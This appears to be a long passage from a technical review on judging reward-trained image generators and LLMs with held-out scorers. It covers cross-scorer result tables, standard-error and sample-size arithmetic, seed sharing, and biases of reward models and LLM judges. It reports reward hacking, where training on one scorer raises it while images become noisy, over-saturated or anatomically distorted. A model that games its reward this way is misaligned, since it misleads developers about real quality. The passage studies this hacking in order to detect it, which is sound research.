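| Aesthetic | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |

The images support the lower scores. He and colleagues show noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds and other visible defects.

CLIPScore barely changed in the first run and rose slightly in the second. These scores may have been accurate, since GenEval training teaches a generator to include the right objects and colours, which should improve the match with the prompt. But a developer who used CLIPScore as the only held-out scorer would have missed the drop in image quality.

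GARDO, the remedy that He and colleagues propose, applies the KL penalty only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of the total. These are the images that rank much higher under the training reward than under two other scorers, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Because these two scorers influence what the generator learns, they are not fully held out in evaluations of GARDO.

The exclusion makes little difference to the text-rendering result. With GARDO, text accuracy reached 0.92 after 600 steps, and the three remaining scores stayed level or improved (PickScore 22.41, CLIPScore 28.7, HPSv3 9.75). The exclusion matters more for GenEval, where the two scorers that GARDO used both ended above their original values. Of the other three, only CLIPScore improved. PickScore fell to 22.34 and HPSv3 to 9.27, although both stayed well above their values in the run without a penalty.

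### Train on one, score on all

A fuller test trains a separate generator on each scorer and evaluates every generator with all the scorers. Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) did this in *MEND*, using SD3.5-M and four training rewards. Their method makes small changes to an image in the direction that raises its reward. It accepts a change only if the reward gain is large enough relative to the size of the change, then trains the generator to make similar changes itself.

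Each run lasted 100 updates. The researchers then generated five images for each of the 200 DrawBench prompts. In the table, rows are training rewards and columns are scorers. Bold marks the score from the reward used to train that run.

| Training reward | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | −0.52 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| PickScore | **24.03** | 1.13 | 0.301 | 0.273 |
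| ImageReward | 22.33 | **1.51** | 0.303 | 0.266 |
| HPSv2.1 | 23.06 | 1.21 | **0.360** | 0.268 |
| CLIPScore | 22.27 | 0.98 | 0.268 | **0.314** |

Every run improved on every scorer. To compare columns with different units, an evaluator can calculate how much of the gain from training directly on a scorer also appears in a run that never used it. Training on HPSv2.1 raised that score by 0.153, and training on PickScore raised it by 0.094:

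$$\frac{0.301 - 0.207}{0.360 - 0.207} = \frac{0.094}{0.153} \approx 61\%.$$

The same calculation for every combination gives twelve shares, which range from 36% to 85%:

| Training reward | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | – | 81% | 61% | 45% |
| ImageReward | 51% | – | 63% | 36% |
| HPSv2.1 | 72% | 85% | – | 39% |
| CLIPScore | 49% | 74% | 40% | – |

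Shared base networks explain only part of this pattern. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are built on the same version of CLIP and, as expected, the HPSv2.1 run did best on PickScore of the three runs that hadn't trained on it. But on HPSv2.1, the ImageReward run did as well as the PickScore run, although ImageReward has a different base network.

Saini and colleagues also trained a run on HPSv3, which raised its HPSv3 score from −6.44 to 8.75. The run trained on HPSv2.1 reached 7.12 on HPSv3, which is 89% of that gain. The HPSv3 run achieved only 63% of the HPSv2.1 run's gain on HPSv2.1, about the same share as for ImageReward, so the close relationship between the two HPS scorers might not fully explain the 89%.

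The method's developers did these runs themselves, one per training reward. They made their design decisions using the first 64 DrawBench prompts, which are also in the full test. On the other 136 prompts, the PickScore run gained 3.50 points on its training reward, compared with 3.45 on the full set, so there is no sign that the method was tuned to the first 64. But the developers also recorded ImageReward and HPSv3 scores while comparing versions of the method. If those scores influenced their choices, the two scorers were not entirely held out.

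Held-out scores can fall while the training reward rises. When Saini and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score for 200 updates, it rose from 5.16 to 9.66, while PickScore fell from 20.62 to 18.43 and CLIPScore from 0.239 to 0.099. They describe every other evaluator as collapsing, but HPSv3 fell only from −6.58 to −6.71. It may have had little room to fall because the original images already scored very low.

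### How the baseline changes the shares

The original images scored low partly because of a sampling setting. Image generators commonly use classifier-free guidance, which compares the predictions made with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. The four-by-four table uses a guidance value of 1, which means no exaggeration, while the researchers' main setting for the original SD3.5-M is 4.5.

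Changing that setting improves the original generator without any training:

| Scorer | Original, guidance 1 | Original, guidance 4.5 | Run trained on this scorer, guidance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 20.58 | 22.35 | 24.03 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.360 |
| ImageReward | −0.52 | 0.83 | 1.51 |
| CLIPScore | 0.239 | 0.283 | 0.314 |

Guidance alone provides 48% to 67% of the gains from training. On CLIPScore, the original generator with guidance scores higher than all three runs trained on other rewards and sampled without guidance.

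Saini and colleagues also scored the trained runs at guidance 4.5, which allows a comparison with the stronger baseline. The PickScore run's share of the HPSv2.1 gain hardly changes, at 62%. But the other eleven shares fall, some of them dramatically. The ImageReward run's share of the PickScore gain drops from 51% to 4%, and its share of the CLIPScore gain drops from 36% to 3%. (The CLIPScore gain is now so small that rounding can shift the share by a few percentage points.)

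A user could therefore have gotten most of the ImageReward run's apparent improvement on PickScore by turning on guidance in the original generator. For someone deciding whether to adopt a trained generator, the original at its best available setting is the more useful baseline.

### What the remaining gap contains

The 61% on HPSv2.1 compares two different generators, so it doesn't show that 61% of the gain is real and the other 39% is inflation. The HPSv2.1 run may score higher because it exploits that scorer's errors, or because it learned something valuable that PickScore doesn't measure.

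Two hypothetical explanations fit the same scores. In the first, HPSv2.1 correctly gives higher scores to natural-looking hands, which PickScore ignores. The HPSv2.1 run draws better hands, so its whole gain of 0.153 is real. In the second, the HPSv2.1 run's extra 0.059 comes from a texture that HPSv2.1 scores too highly. Both runs also use brighter colours than people want, which adds 0.040 to their HPSv2.1 scores. The real gain is then only 0.054 in either run, or 35% of the HPSv2.1 run's measured gain.

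Under the second explanation, the shared part can be inflated too. This explanation has some support, because Saini and colleagues note that many of their images are more saturated and attribute this to the reward scoring such images higher. Human comparisons of the two runs could distinguish between the explanations.

### A lead that reverses on another scorer

The same problem arises when comparing finished generators. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method that treats high-scoring images as positive examples and low-scoring ones as negative examples. Saini and colleagues compared a DiffusionNFT generator trained on five rewards with a MEND generator trained on three (PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore), sampling both at guidance 1.

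| Scorer | Training reward for MEND? | MEND | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Yes | 23.89 | 23.82 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.344 | 0.331 |
| CLIPScore | Yes | 0.300 | 0.292 |
| HPSv3 | No | 5.87 | 7.50 |
| ImageReward | No | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| Aesthetic | No | 5.92 | 6.02 |

MEND leads on all three rewards used in its training but trails on all three held-out reward models. Its lead on HPSv2.1 is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer its images, especially since the ranking reverses on the newer HPSv3.

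The reversal doesn't prove that DiffusionNFT is better either. The comparison names MEND's training rewards but describes DiffusionNFT only as a five-reward model. If HPSv3 was one of the five, DiffusionNFT had the same advantage on HPSv3 that MEND had on its own rewards. A separate DiffusionNFT run trained only on HPSv3 reached 9.14 at the same guidance setting, well above the five-reward model's 7.50. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that HPSv3 was not among the five.

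HPSv3 scores also depend heavily on how the images are sampled. MEND's PickScore run has an HPSv3 score of 3.71 at guidance 1 and 7.15 at guidance 4.5, a difference about twice the gap between the two generators in the table. The original SD3.5-M scores 2.72 in the MEND experiments, at guidance 4.5, and 9.70 in the GARDO experiments, although both used DrawBench at 512 by 512 pixels and got almost identical PickScore values. HPSv3 scores from separate papers are therefore not safe to compare without rescoring the images in one setup.

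Counting how many scorers favour a generator can also be misleading. Saini and colleagues report that MEND's PickScore run beats the PickScore version of Flow-GRPO on five of six evaluators. One of those five is PickScore, the training reward for both, so MEND wins on four of the five held-out evaluators. Some differences are small, such as 0.319 against 0.316 on HPSv2.1.

A test outside this group of scorers gave a different result. On text rendering, which neither generator had trained on, MEND scored 0.53 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68. Liu and colleagues measured 0.59 for the original SD3.5-M on the same benchmark, so MEND's PickScore training may have made the generator worse at rendering text while all six other scores went up.

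## How many samples per prompt are needed?

Up to five samples per prompt are usually enough to measure one generator's average score, because the choice of prompts soon becomes the main source of random error. Ten or twenty can still be worthwhile when comparing two similar generators on the same prompts, because much of the variation between prompts cancels out, so the variation among samples for each prompt matters more.

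### The error in one mean score

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ prompts at random, takes $k$ samples for each and scores them all with a held-out reward model. The score of sample $j$ for prompt $i$ is

$$r_{ij} = \mu + a_i + w_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the generator's expected score over all prompts, $a_i$ is prompt $i$'s expected score minus $\mu$, and $w_{ij}$ is the score of sample $j$ for prompt $i$ minus that prompt's expected score. The between-prompt variance, $\sigma_b^2$, is the variance of $a_i$, and the within-prompt variance, $\sigma_w^2$, is the variance of $w_{ij}$ averaged over prompts.

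Averaging the $k$ samples for one prompt divides the variance of $w_{ij}$ by $k$. It does nothing to $a_i$, which all $k$ samples share. The prompt's mean score therefore has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k$, and averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides all of that by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}.$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the value they estimate. With 200 prompts and both variances equal to 1, the standard error is 0.100 for one sample per prompt, 0.077 for five and 0.072 for twenty. Adding samples without adding prompts can't reduce it below about 0.071.

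*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same decomposition for tests that mark a language model's answers as right or wrong. If the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the within-question variance is twice the between-question variance, so repeats help somewhat more. Sampling two answers per question removes a third of the total variance and sampling four removes half, but no number can remove more than two thirds.

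For image generators, repeats may help less. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts with several generators and found that the average PickScore varied greatly from prompt to prompt. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that CLIP and HPSv2.1 scores barely differ among images for one prompt, though it supports this only with examples. If $\sigma_w^2$ is much smaller than $\sigma_b^2$, even the first few repeats do little to make a single mean more precise.

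### Comparing two generators on the same prompts

Most evaluations ask whether one generator beats another. If both answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract their scores prompt by prompt, and anything that makes a prompt easy or hard for both cancels. What remains is the true difference on each prompt, which varies because a change may help portraits more than landscapes. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance of that true difference across prompts. If the two generators have the same within-prompt variance and their samples are independent,

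$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_A - \hat R_B) = \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{nk}.$$

The 2 appears because both generators contribute sampling noise. The table again uses 200 prompts and variances of 1, and sets $\omega$ to 0.3, a plausible value for a generator and a lightly tuned version of it. The middle column shows what the standard error would be if each generator had answered its own random set of 200 prompts.

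| Samples per prompt | One generator | Two generators, different prompts | Two generators, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.072 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| No limit | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.021 |

Drawing twenty samples per prompt reduces the error by 70% when comparing generators on the same prompts, but by only 28% when evaluating a single generator. The difference arises because prompt difficulty cancels out in the comparison, so nearly all the remaining error is sampling noise, which more samples per prompt reduce.

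Evaluators can calculate the standard error without knowing the two variances. They can average the $k$ scores for each prompt and generator, subtract one generator's average from the other's on each prompt, and divide the standard deviation of the $n$ differences by $\sqrt n$. But they do need the variances to plan the next evaluation, and it's easy to overestimate $\omega^2$ by using the variance of the observed differences, which includes sampling noise. With five samples per prompt, the observed differences in the example have a variance of $0.09 + 2/5 = 0.49$, so their standard deviation is 0.7 rather than 0.3. To estimate $\omega^2$, evaluators have to subtract the estimated sampling noise, $2\sigma_w^2/k$, from the observed variance.

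Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that without this correction, estimates from five answers per problem had a typical error of 70% for pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Adding problems didn't reduce the error.

### How large are the two terms in practice?

Wang measured both terms for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. In most tests, paired comparisons had more noise from sampling than from the choice of questions. On MATH500, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from sampling one answer per question. For two coding models trained from the same checkpoint, the ratio was about a sixth. The ratio in the example above is about a fifth, which is between these two cases.

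The coding comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. When Wang ignored the pairing, the difference between the two models was too small to distinguish from noise. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging the results of five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

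On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming questions, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also sampling many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures come from tests with right and wrong answers, and nobody has shown that the required gap shrinks by the same ratios for reward model scores.

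Miller advises against reducing sampling noise by lowering the generator's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, even though this takes less compute than drawing more samples. The evaluation would then describe a generator that users may never encounter, and the change may only convert sampling noise into variance between questions. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At zero temperature it gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of one answer per question at the normal temperature, so the error is no smaller, and resampling can no longer reduce it. Wang found this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, where most of the noise came from differences between questions at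 a temperature of 0.2 and from sampling at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

### New prompts or more samples?

If the evaluator can afford a fixed number $N = nk$ of samples from each generator, the variance of the comparison is

$$\frac{k\,\omega^2 + 2\sigma_w^2}{N},$$

which grows with $k$. The best plan is then one sample for each of $N$ different prompts. A new prompt averages out both kinds of variation, whereas a repeat averages out only one.

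The penalty for repeating can be small, though. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference $\delta$. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, it is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big(\omega^2 + 2\sigma_w^2/k\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

To detect a difference of 0.1 in the running example, an evaluator needs:

| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Total samples from both generators |
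|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,641 | 3,282 |
| 5 | 385 | 3,850 |
| 20 | 150 | 6,000 |

Taking five samples per prompt requires 17% more samples than taking one, but less than a quarter of the prompts.

That trade is attractive when prompts are expensive. Someone may have to write them, check them for errors or obtain permission to use them. Suppose each prompt costs $c_p$ and each sample costs $c_s$ to generate and score, so that a comparison of two generators costs $n(c_p + 2kc_s)$. Multiplying this by the variance gives

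$$\big(\omega^2 + 2\sigma_w^2/k\big)\big(c_p + 2kc_s\big).$$

Only two of the four products depend on $k$, namely $2\omega^2 c_s k$ and $2\sigma_w^2 c_p/k$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$k^{*} = \frac{\sigma_w}{\omega}\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_s}}.$$

For a single generator, the same steps give this formula with $\sigma_b$ in place of $\omega$. If a prompt costs $1 and a sample costs 10 cents, the best $k$ is about 3 for a single generator and 10 or 11 for the comparison. With $600 to spend on the comparison, ten samples from each generator for each of 200 prompts give a standard error of 0.038. Five samples for 300 prompts and twenty samples for 120 prompts both give 0.040, so a rough guess at $k^{*}$ is good enough. But one sample for each of 500 prompts gives 0.065.

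Repeats are also the better choice when no prompts can be added to the benchmark. How far they can reduce the error depends on what the evaluator is claiming. If the 200 prompts represent a larger population, the error in the example can't fall below 0.021. If she cares only about those 200 prompts, the term $\omega^2/n$ disappears, and enough repeats can make the error as small as she likes. Wang gives a driving test with published questions as an example of this second case, but thinks it is rare because people usually want to know about the ability behind the answers.

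Another option is to vary the wording of the prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines how to allocate a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The standard strategy's error stopped falling once it had used all the available questions. Spreading further calls over different wordings of the instructions eventually halved the error. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings, so even modest differences between wordings can matter once the other errors are small.

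Finally, some questions concern individual prompts, and new prompts can't answer them. A developer may want to know which requests her generator handles badly. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which measures stereotypes in generated images, found that its scores from two single seeds had a correlation of only 0.62. (A seed is the number that fixes a generator's random choices.) The reliability of an average over $k$ samples is

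$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k},$$

and a value of 0.62 at $k = 1$ implies 0.83 at $k = 3$, exactly what the benchmark reports. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.9 needs about six images per prompt and 0.95 needs about twelve.

Generating several images per prompt also shows how consistent a generator is. *TIQA* (2026), a study of text quality in images, found that among generators with similarly high average scores, some varied much more than others across five seeds. A user who generates only one image is more likely to get a poor result from a more variable generator. The study suggests reporting the share of images above a quality threshold, or a low percentile of the scores, alongside the mean.

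The number of samples can vary by prompt. Kim and colleagues found that the spread of PickScore differed from one prompt to another. To estimate the average over a fixed set of prompts, it is best to make the number of samples proportional to each prompt's standard deviation, so a prompt with three times the spread gets three times the samples. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) sets a stricter goal for repeated calls to an LLM judge: minimising the largest error on any single item. This requires numbers proportional to the variance, so an item with three times the spread gets nine times the calls. In either case, the evaluator should average within each prompt first, or the prompts with more samples will count for too much in the final mean.

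### Treating every score as independent

With 200 prompts and 20 samples each, an evaluator has 4,000 scores. Applying the usual standard error formula to all of them gives $\sqrt{2/4000} = 0.022$, but the correct value is 0.072. A 95% interval based on 0.022 would contain the true mean only about 45% of the time.

The usual formula assumes that each score is an independent draw, but 20 samples for a difficult prompt all tend to score low. Clustered standard errors correct for this. They replace the usual variance with

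$$\frac{1}{n^2k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}(r_{ij} - \bar r)\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of all the scores. The inner sum adds up the deviations for one prompt before squaring them. If they are independent, they partly cancel. If they all point the same way, they reinforce one another and the standard error grows. When every prompt has the same number of samples, this is practically the same as averaging within each prompt and treating the $n$ averages as the data.

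Pooling understates the standard error less in the paired comparison, because taking differences has already cancelled most of what the samples for a prompt have in common. With five samples per prompt, the pooled standard error is 0.046 instead of 0.050. With twenty, it is 0.023 instead of 0.031, which is still enough of an error to make a doubtful result look clear.

Prompts can form clusters too. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on several benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was 1.9 times the ordinary one. An image benchmark with prompts for a red bus, a blue bus and a green bus has the same problem, so its evaluator should cluster by template.

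Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the data alone can't show whether to cluster standard errors, because the answer depends on whether the population contains clusters missing from the sample. In one simulation, they sampled individuals at random from a population whose 100 clusters all appeared in the data. The ordinary standard error of 0.004 was correct, while the clustered one was 0.100. An evaluator who generalises to new prompts should therefore cluster by prompt. If she makes claims only about the benchmark's prompts, clustering would overstate the error, and she should calculate it from the within-prompt variance alone.

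### When do shared seeds help?

An image generator starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. If two generators start from the same noise, their pictures may share a composition, and a lucky start may then raise both scores. Let $c$ be the correlation between the two generators' within-prompt deviations when they share a seed. The sampling term in the comparison becomes

$$\frac{2\sigma_w^2(1-c)}{nk}.$$

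With $c = 0.5$ and five samples per prompt, sharing seeds lowers the standard error in the example from 0.050 to 0.038, the same as using ten independent samples per prompt. If $c$ is zero, sharing seeds does not increase the standard error.

The correlation is most likely to be high when one generator is a lightly tuned copy of the other and both use the same sampling method and image size. Unrelated generators will usually turn the same noise into unrelated pictures. With language models, the benefit should also fade quickly, because the texts diverge after the first word on which the models differ. *Images Talk Back* (2026) uses the same starting noise for every method it compares, with 553 GenEval prompts and six seeds per prompt, but does not report how much this helps. Evaluators can estimate $c$ from a small pilot run. They should then subtract scores seed by seed or prompt by prompt,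 because formulas for independent samples, such as Wang's, would not include the gain.

Kim and colleagues tested one generator, DreamShaper, and found very little correlation between how well a given noise scored on one prompt and on another. This suggests that, for DreamShaper, one unusually good seed is unlikely to raise the scores on every prompt when the same five seeds are reused.

### Noise in published image comparisons

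Image papers often report small score gaps without error estimates. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) is an exception. On the DrawBench prompts, its method raised PickScore by 0.203, with a 95% interval from 0.089 to 0.314. MEND's lead over DiffusionNFT on the same scorer and prompts was 0.07. That comparison used five images per prompt and different generators, so its interval may be narrower, but a gap of 0.07 is hard to trust without one.

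In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) generated one image for each of 1,000 prompts with each of four generators, and did this with three different seeds. PixArt-Sigma scored higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CLIPScore with two of the seeds and lower with the third. The order of one pair of generators also changed with the seed under DSGScore, which checks an image by asking questions about it. VQAScore ranked the generators the same way with all three seeds.

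Any scorer will sometimes reverse two generators that are nearly equal, so Zhang and Wan are too harsh in concluding that a scorer is less trustworthy if its rankings change with the seed. The two generators that CLIPScore reversed differ by only about 0.05 in average score over the three seeds. Three matching rankings aren't strong evidence of a stable order either, since two equally good generators would land in the same order on all three seeds a quarter of the time. *WISE* (2025), a benchmark of world knowledge in images, ran representative generators with five seeds and found narrow intervals and stable ranks.

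Differences that look tiny can also be reliable. *Correcting Guided Diffusion Trajectories with Spectral Alignment* (2026) reports HPSv2 averages of 0.2800 for its method and 0.2750 for ordinary guidance, over ten seeds with 1,000 randomly sampled prompts each. The gap of 0.0050 is more than ten times the standard deviation across seeds (0.0003 to 0.0004).

If every run uses the same prompts, the standard deviation across seeds doesn't include variation from the choice of prompts. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) reports five runs of one method on the same prompts, in which the average ImageReward score of the worst image in each set ranged from 0.54 to 0.59. The standard deviation across these runs is about 0.026, while the paper's confidence intervals over prompts imply a standard error of about 0.04. Across the same runs, the held-out scores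 ranged from 6.40 to 6.63 for HPSv3 and from 20.69 to 20.72 for PickScore.

Five runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Wang recommends calculating it from the variation within each question, because this uses every question and not just five averages. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, this method made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller.

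### What more samples cannot fix

Drawing more samples does not change the held-out reward model's bias, so even a very narrow confidence interval can miss the generative model's true quality.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured a related limit for LLM judges by splitting 350,000 scores into their sources of variation. A judge may favour one system's style more than other judges do, and adding items doesn't average out this preference. With a single judge, the smallest reliably detectable difference on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, was 0.63 points on a 0–5 scale with 30 items and still 0.54 with 80. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand recovered were smaller than this.

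These thresholds are for claims that should also hold under another judge from the same panel, which is a stricter standard than showing that one judge's preference is real. Anand also deliberately included a weak judge among the nine. When judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, their disagreement about systems almost vanished, though this test covered only 11 systems. The same algebra also applies to reward models.

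Generating more samples per prompt doesn't show how much a result depends on a lucky training run. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein et al., 2026) distinguishes noise in the evaluation from noise in training, which comes mainly from the random seed. One training run can shift the scores on many prompts together, so averaging over prompts doesn't remove the shift. If scores from repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 0.1, a comparison of two methods with one run each has a standard error of at least 0.14, however many images the evaluator generates. Training noise doesn't matter when choosing between two finished generators, but showing that one training method is better requires several runs of each.

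The scorer can also be random. An ordinary reward model always gives the same output the same score, but an LLM judge that samples its verdict may not. If the judge's own noise has variance $\sigma_s^2$ and it scores each output $m$ times, the within-prompt variance becomes $\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_s^2/m$. Rescoring the same output reduces only the second term. Scoring a new output helps average out both, so it is the better choice unless generating outputs takes much more compute than judging them.

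Lowering the judge's temperature has the same drawback as lowering the generator's. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, lowered a Qwen judge's temperature from 1 to 0. The chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to under 1%, but their measure of how much the verdicts depended on the wording of the judge's instructions rose nearly fivefold. An evaluator who used only one wording would see repeatable verdicts and miss this dependence.

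Caching can also hide the noise. When Anand first repeated the judge calls, the service returned a stored copy of the earlier response in 99.8% of cases, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Before trusting such a result, evaluators should check that each response has its own identifier.

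## What do held-out reward models fail to see?

Held-out reward models can miss defects that reward models in general rarely penalise, and they can give higher scores for features that have little to do with quality, such as length. They cannot measure the diversity of a set of outputs, because they score one output at a time. A reward model also stops being held out once developers use its scores to choose between versions of a generator.

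### Defects that scorers rarely penalise

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with four different rewards. The first was HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3. The second was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third was ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO. They tracked the runs with eight scorers.

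Those scorers detected part of the damage. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered the HPS, aesthetic and image-quality scores, while training on HPS lowered the scores for matching the prompt. But under all four rewards, the images contained distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether scorers penalise such defects, Hong and colleagues used human judgement to help assemble 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and a flawed one for the same prompt. The accuracy in the table counts a tie as half right.

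| Scorer | Prefers clean | Tie | Prefers flawed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
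| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Random guessing would get about 101 pairs right, give or take 14. HPS and DeQA are within that range, so on these pairs they are no better than guessing. The aesthetic score and MANIQA fall below it, so they tend to score the flawed image higher. Averaging these four scorers would give almost no protection against distorted objects, even though they are separate networks.

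UnifiedReward's main weakness is that it often gives both images in a pair the same score, which lowers its accuracy. In the 110 pairs where its scores differed, it preferred the clean image 86 times, or 78%. ImageReward also clearly beats guessing, so existing scorers do contain some information about defects.

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, the detector in the last row of the table. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They used an automatic search to improve the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. They also measured the accuracy of 0.80 themselves, on pairs they chose, and any overlap between those pairs and the 200 images would inflate it.

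Ratings by GPT-4o, a separate judge, partly support this. When Hong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on HPS, GPT-4o's average rating for realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47, while its average for aesthetics rose from 0.55 to 0.65. With ArtifactReward added to the training reward, realism was 0.66 and aesthetics 0.58. For the 1-billion-parameter version, however, training on HPS alone raised the realism rating from 0.36 to 0.45. The smaller model's original images may have been even worse, or GPT-4o may have failed to detect the distortions.

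*MagicMirror* (2025), a data set and benchmark for defects in generated images, found that abnormal human anatomy was the most common kind and that open vision-language models were poor at spotting defects without further training. But because correctly drawn hands are scarce in generated images, a trained detector can learn that any picture with hands is defective. It would then penalise a generator for drawing people at all.

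An evaluator can still add a purpose-built detector to the panel, as long as it isn't used in training. She should also look at a few dozen images herself, because a detector only covers the defects its developers thought of.

### Tastes that have little to do with quality

Some reward models give higher scores to lists, long answers or saturated colours, as previous sections described. When such a model is used as the held-out evaluator, its score is inflated whenever training strengthens the feature it rewards. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, for example, both HPS and the aesthetic score rose while the images became over-saturated. A developer who used the aesthetic score as the held-out evaluator would have taken its rise as confirmation that the images had improved.

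Length bias is the best-studied bias in language models, and its direction varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested it on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made much longer and remain correct. An older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured the longer answers, while some state-of-the-art ones overcorrected and penalised them. If training makes answers longer, a held-out model that penalises length can understate a real improvement.

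People like length too, so part of this preference may reflect true quality as the evaluator has defined it. But the preference seems stronger in reward models than in people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), superficial features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of humans. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a useful test set for checking a candidate evaluator. It contains real pairs of answers in which the longer one is at least 1.3 times the length of the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one.

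Some remedies correct the scorer directly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts a reward model while it scores, without retraining it. The method targets five features, including length, paragraph count, bold text and exclamation marks. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several related features, correcting one of them redirects optimisation towards the others. For example, if a developer removes the length bias from both the training reward and the held-out model, the generator may start using more headings, and both scores may rise again.

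### The same answer in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used four reward models and four LLM judges to score professional translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic received some of the highest scores, and English, French and Italian some of the lowest. For the judges, the difference was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of web text was −0.81, so languages with less text tended to score higher.

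The usual accuracy test compares answers within one language, so it does not detect differences in scoring between languages. Most of the evaluators Zhou and colleagues tested picked the better of two answers in the same language more than 90% of the time. But with one passing score for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. In one example, a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech failed in English with a score of −4.51 and passed in Ukrainian with +3.57, although the reward model ranked it below the better answer in both languages.

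The arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores helps explain how this can happen, because a reward model can give every answer to a Hindi prompt a few extra points without ranking any pair differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because LLM judges show the same pattern and have no such constant. Zhou and colleagues found that scores tend to be higher when a model is less certain about the text, but scores still differed by language after they accounted for this.

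A reward model's bonus for the language of the prompt cancels out when an evaluator compares two generators on the same prompts, but not when she uses raw scores to claim that her generator is better in Hindi than in English. Even the same-prompt comparison is unsafe if one generator starts answering in a different language, as in the earlier example of Chinese text in place of Icelandic.

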